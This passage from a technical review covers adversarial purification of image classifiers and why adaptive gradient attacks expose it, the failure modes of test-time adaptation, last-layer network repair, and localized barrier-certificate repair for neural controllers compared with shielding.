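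However, the rebuilt image may differ from the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely reverse an attacker's changes and more often smooth them into a consistent direction. An attacker who knows the purifier can look for changes that still cause an error after this smoothing.

Finding those changes takes a lot of computation, so weak tests have made purifiers look stronger than they are. A common shortcut, BPDA, runs the purifier but calculates the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that this works reasonably well for blurring or JPEG compression, which change clean images little, but poorly for diffusion models, which change them a lot. High accuracy under BPDA is therefore weak evidence that a purifier is robust. An exact gradient has to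 pass through every denoising step, and there can be up to several hundred, according to *NADD* (2026). *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to compute exact gradients with less memory.

Stronger tests give much lower figures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites one study that used full gradients, averaged over random draws, and estimated robust accuracy at 46.84%. Another study also controlled the randomness, and the figure fell to 16.8%. That may be too pessimistic, because a real attacker usually can't predict the noise, but the drop suggests that much of the protection came from randomness rather than from removing the attack. Randomness also protects less against an attacker who can keep trying.

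*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much work such a test requires. A first attack on a diffusion purifier did no better than random noise. A second, on a weakened version with only nine denoising steps, ran for two days on two high-end graphics processors and reduced worst-case accuracy on 64 images to 14.1%. That figure may partly reflect the purifier's own random errors. If one wrong answer in 100 iterations counts as a failure, a purifier that errs randomly 2% of the time would have a worst-case accuracy of about 13% without any attack.

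*FlowPure* (2025), which proposes a different generative model for purification, concludes that no purifier it tested has "practical viability" against attackers with full access. Claims to the contrary need a close look. For example, *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its defence performs about as well against adaptive attacks as against standard ones, but part of that defence stops gradients from reaching the attacker, which is a form of gradient obfuscation.

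Purification can also be too slow. If one denoising step takes 10 milliseconds, 100 steps take a second, and a car at 40 mph travels 18 metres in that time.

### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation updates a network using the unlabelled inputs it receives. TENT, a standard method, changes only the scale and shift parameters in the normalization layers. For each batch of B images, it adjusts them to lower the average entropy of the predictions:

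(1/B) Σᵦ H(p(xᵦ))

This can help with fog or a new camera, where the network's features are still useful but their statistics have changed. But the formula doesn't include the correct labels, so a network can minimize it to zero by giving every image the same class with complete certainty. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reported this kind of collapse, and found that adaptation could fail, or even lower accuracy, with small batches, mixed shifts or an uneven sequence of classes.

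Batch normalization was a major cause, because it relies on the batch's mean. If each image contributes one independent value, the mean of four images is typically off by half a standard deviation, and the mean of 64 images by an eighth. In a mixed shift, which *MoETTA* (2025) defines as a batch with images from several new distributions, even a precise mean can be wrong. If half the images are foggy with an average brightness of 0.8 and half are night images with an average of 0.2, the batch mean of 0.5 suits neither group. Normalization methods that don't depend on the batch were more stable in *Adapt in the Wild*, but they also sometimes collapsed.

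*CAMA* (2026), a method for models that link images and text, includes a correction for small batches. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the correction added and the standard deviation of accuracy across repeated runs.

| Test images | Gain, batches of 16 | Gain, batches of 4 | Variation at 4, uncorrected | Variation at 4, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.5 | 7.0 | 4.09 | 0.20 |
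| CIFAR-100-C | 11.5 | 21.0 | 2.79 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet-C | 7.4 | 11.2 | – | – |

Instability on small batches is therefore at least partly fixable, although the gains are over *CAMA* without the correction, not over an unadapted network. On CIFAR-10-C, the full method took 19% longer than TENT. On ImageNet-C, it took about 10 milliseconds per image, plus 9 to 37 seconds of calibration for each corruption. Waiting for a batch to fill can add more delay than the computation. If one image arrives per second and the batch size is 16, the first image waits 15 seconds.

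These results come from corrupted images, and attackers create further problems. An attacker who supplies one image in a batch of four controls a quarter of the mean that the network uses to normalize the other three. Lowering entropy would also reinforce a confident wrong answer, and Lu and colleagues found that attacks often made CLIP more confident. A defender would need tests in which the attacker knows the update rule and controls part of each batch.

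Goodman and colleagues' framework goes further and retrains its classifiers on live images that the classifiers label with high confidence. Retraining made no significant difference when the digits turned by ten degrees at each step, but it helped in trials with data described as changing slowly. The reported steps in those trials were 5 to 20 degrees, so speed may not explain the difference. The framework keeps a reserve copy of the parameters and can require human approval before it replaces them, precautions that any adapting system could use.

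### Repairing the last layer

Neural network repair changes a small number of parameters to correct particular failures. The last layer is the easiest to repair because its logits are weighted sums of the features f̂(x) from the layer before. To make the correct class y beat class k by a margin m on a given image, the new weights w have to satisfy

(w_y − w_k) · f̂(x) ≥ m

Each requirement is linear in the weights, so a standard optimization program can find weights that satisfy all of them or show that none exist. But the repair guarantees correct answers only for the listed images, and an attacker can make others. It also fails if a disguised image has the same features as an ordinary image of another class. The developer has to test the whole network again, as after retraining.

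### Localized certificate repair

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* applies last-layer repair to a safety proof. Lv, Wang and colleagues start with a neural controller and a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state x that satisfies three conditions:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

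B(next state) ≤ λ · B(x) for every other state, with λ between 0 and 1

If B starts at or below zero, it stays there, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose a controller halves its distance x from a target at every step, starts with x between 7 and 8, and must keep x below 10. The certificate B(x) = x − 9 meets the conditions with λ = 0.5. If an obstacle then appears between 1.7 and 2.1, a system starting at 8 moves to 4 and then to 2, inside the obstacle. B(2) is −7, so that state still counts as safe under the old certificate.

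The repair works as follows:

1. Draw a box around the obstacle. By default, it extends beyond the obstacle on each side by twice the obstacle's width.
2. Keep the controller, and solve for new last-layer weights in a copy of the certificate so that the conditions hold inside the box.
3. If no such weights exist, adjust the controller inside the box as well.
4. If that doesn't succeed within a time limit, retrain the controller and certificate for the box alone.
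5. Check that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the system can enter or leave the box.

The conditions must hold at infinitely many states, so the program checks them at a grid of points with a safety margin. If a condition's value can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and every state lies within 0.01 of a grid point, then a value of −0.02 or less at every grid point guarantees that the value never exceeds zero at any state.

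Lv and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems, adding five obstacles to each in turn. The table gives times for the first two.

| System | Retraining from scratch, one obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, second obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 54 s |
| Mountain Car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | Failed within 7,200 s | 932 s | 83 s |

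Every repair succeeded, while retraining from scratch failed on all four systems once there were two or more obstacles. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times covers only the three cases where retraining worked (about 22, 26 and 3.5 times). After five obstacles, the systems' average reward was 16.2% lower than with the original controller.

Repair depends heavily on the size of the box. At 60% of the default margin, it failed on all four systems. A small box may leave a local controller no time to act, as in the halving controller example. There, the default margin gives a box from 0.9 to 2.9, and the system's first state inside it is already in the obstacle. The box has to extend past 4 for a local controller to be able to steer away. But at 140% of the default margin, Mountain Car and the pendulum needed local retraining, which took about 400 and 860 seconds respectively.

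Lv and colleagues also compared repair with shielding, in which a monitor checks every action and replaces unsafe ones. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, repair took 96 seconds in total and every run was safe, while shielding took 573 seconds and succeeded in 97% of runs. Because repair takes time at the start, with one obstacle its total time falls below that of shielding only after about 50 runs on B1 and 130 on the pendulum. Shielding therefore suits obstacles that soon disappear. It could also protect a system during a repair, when the pendulum would otherwise have to stop for more than 15 minutes.

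The guarantee holds only if the developer knows how the controlled system moves from one state to the next, small changes in state or action have limited effects, and another system detects the obstacle and locates it correctly. With several obstacles, the controlled system also must not be able to jump directly from one repaired box to another. The method doesn't explicitly handle sensor noise or differences between the model and the real machine, but the developer can enlarge the unsafe region if they know how large those errors can be.

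Image classifiers rarely meet these assumptions. A robot's developer can use coordinates to draw a box around a new shelf in a factory hall, but nobody can specify the region of pixel space that contains every photograph of a worker in a patterned jacket. Covering pixel space with a grid is also impossible. At 100 points per dimension, a grid for a system with two state variables has 10,000 points, while a grid for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, would have 10⁶¹⁴⁴.
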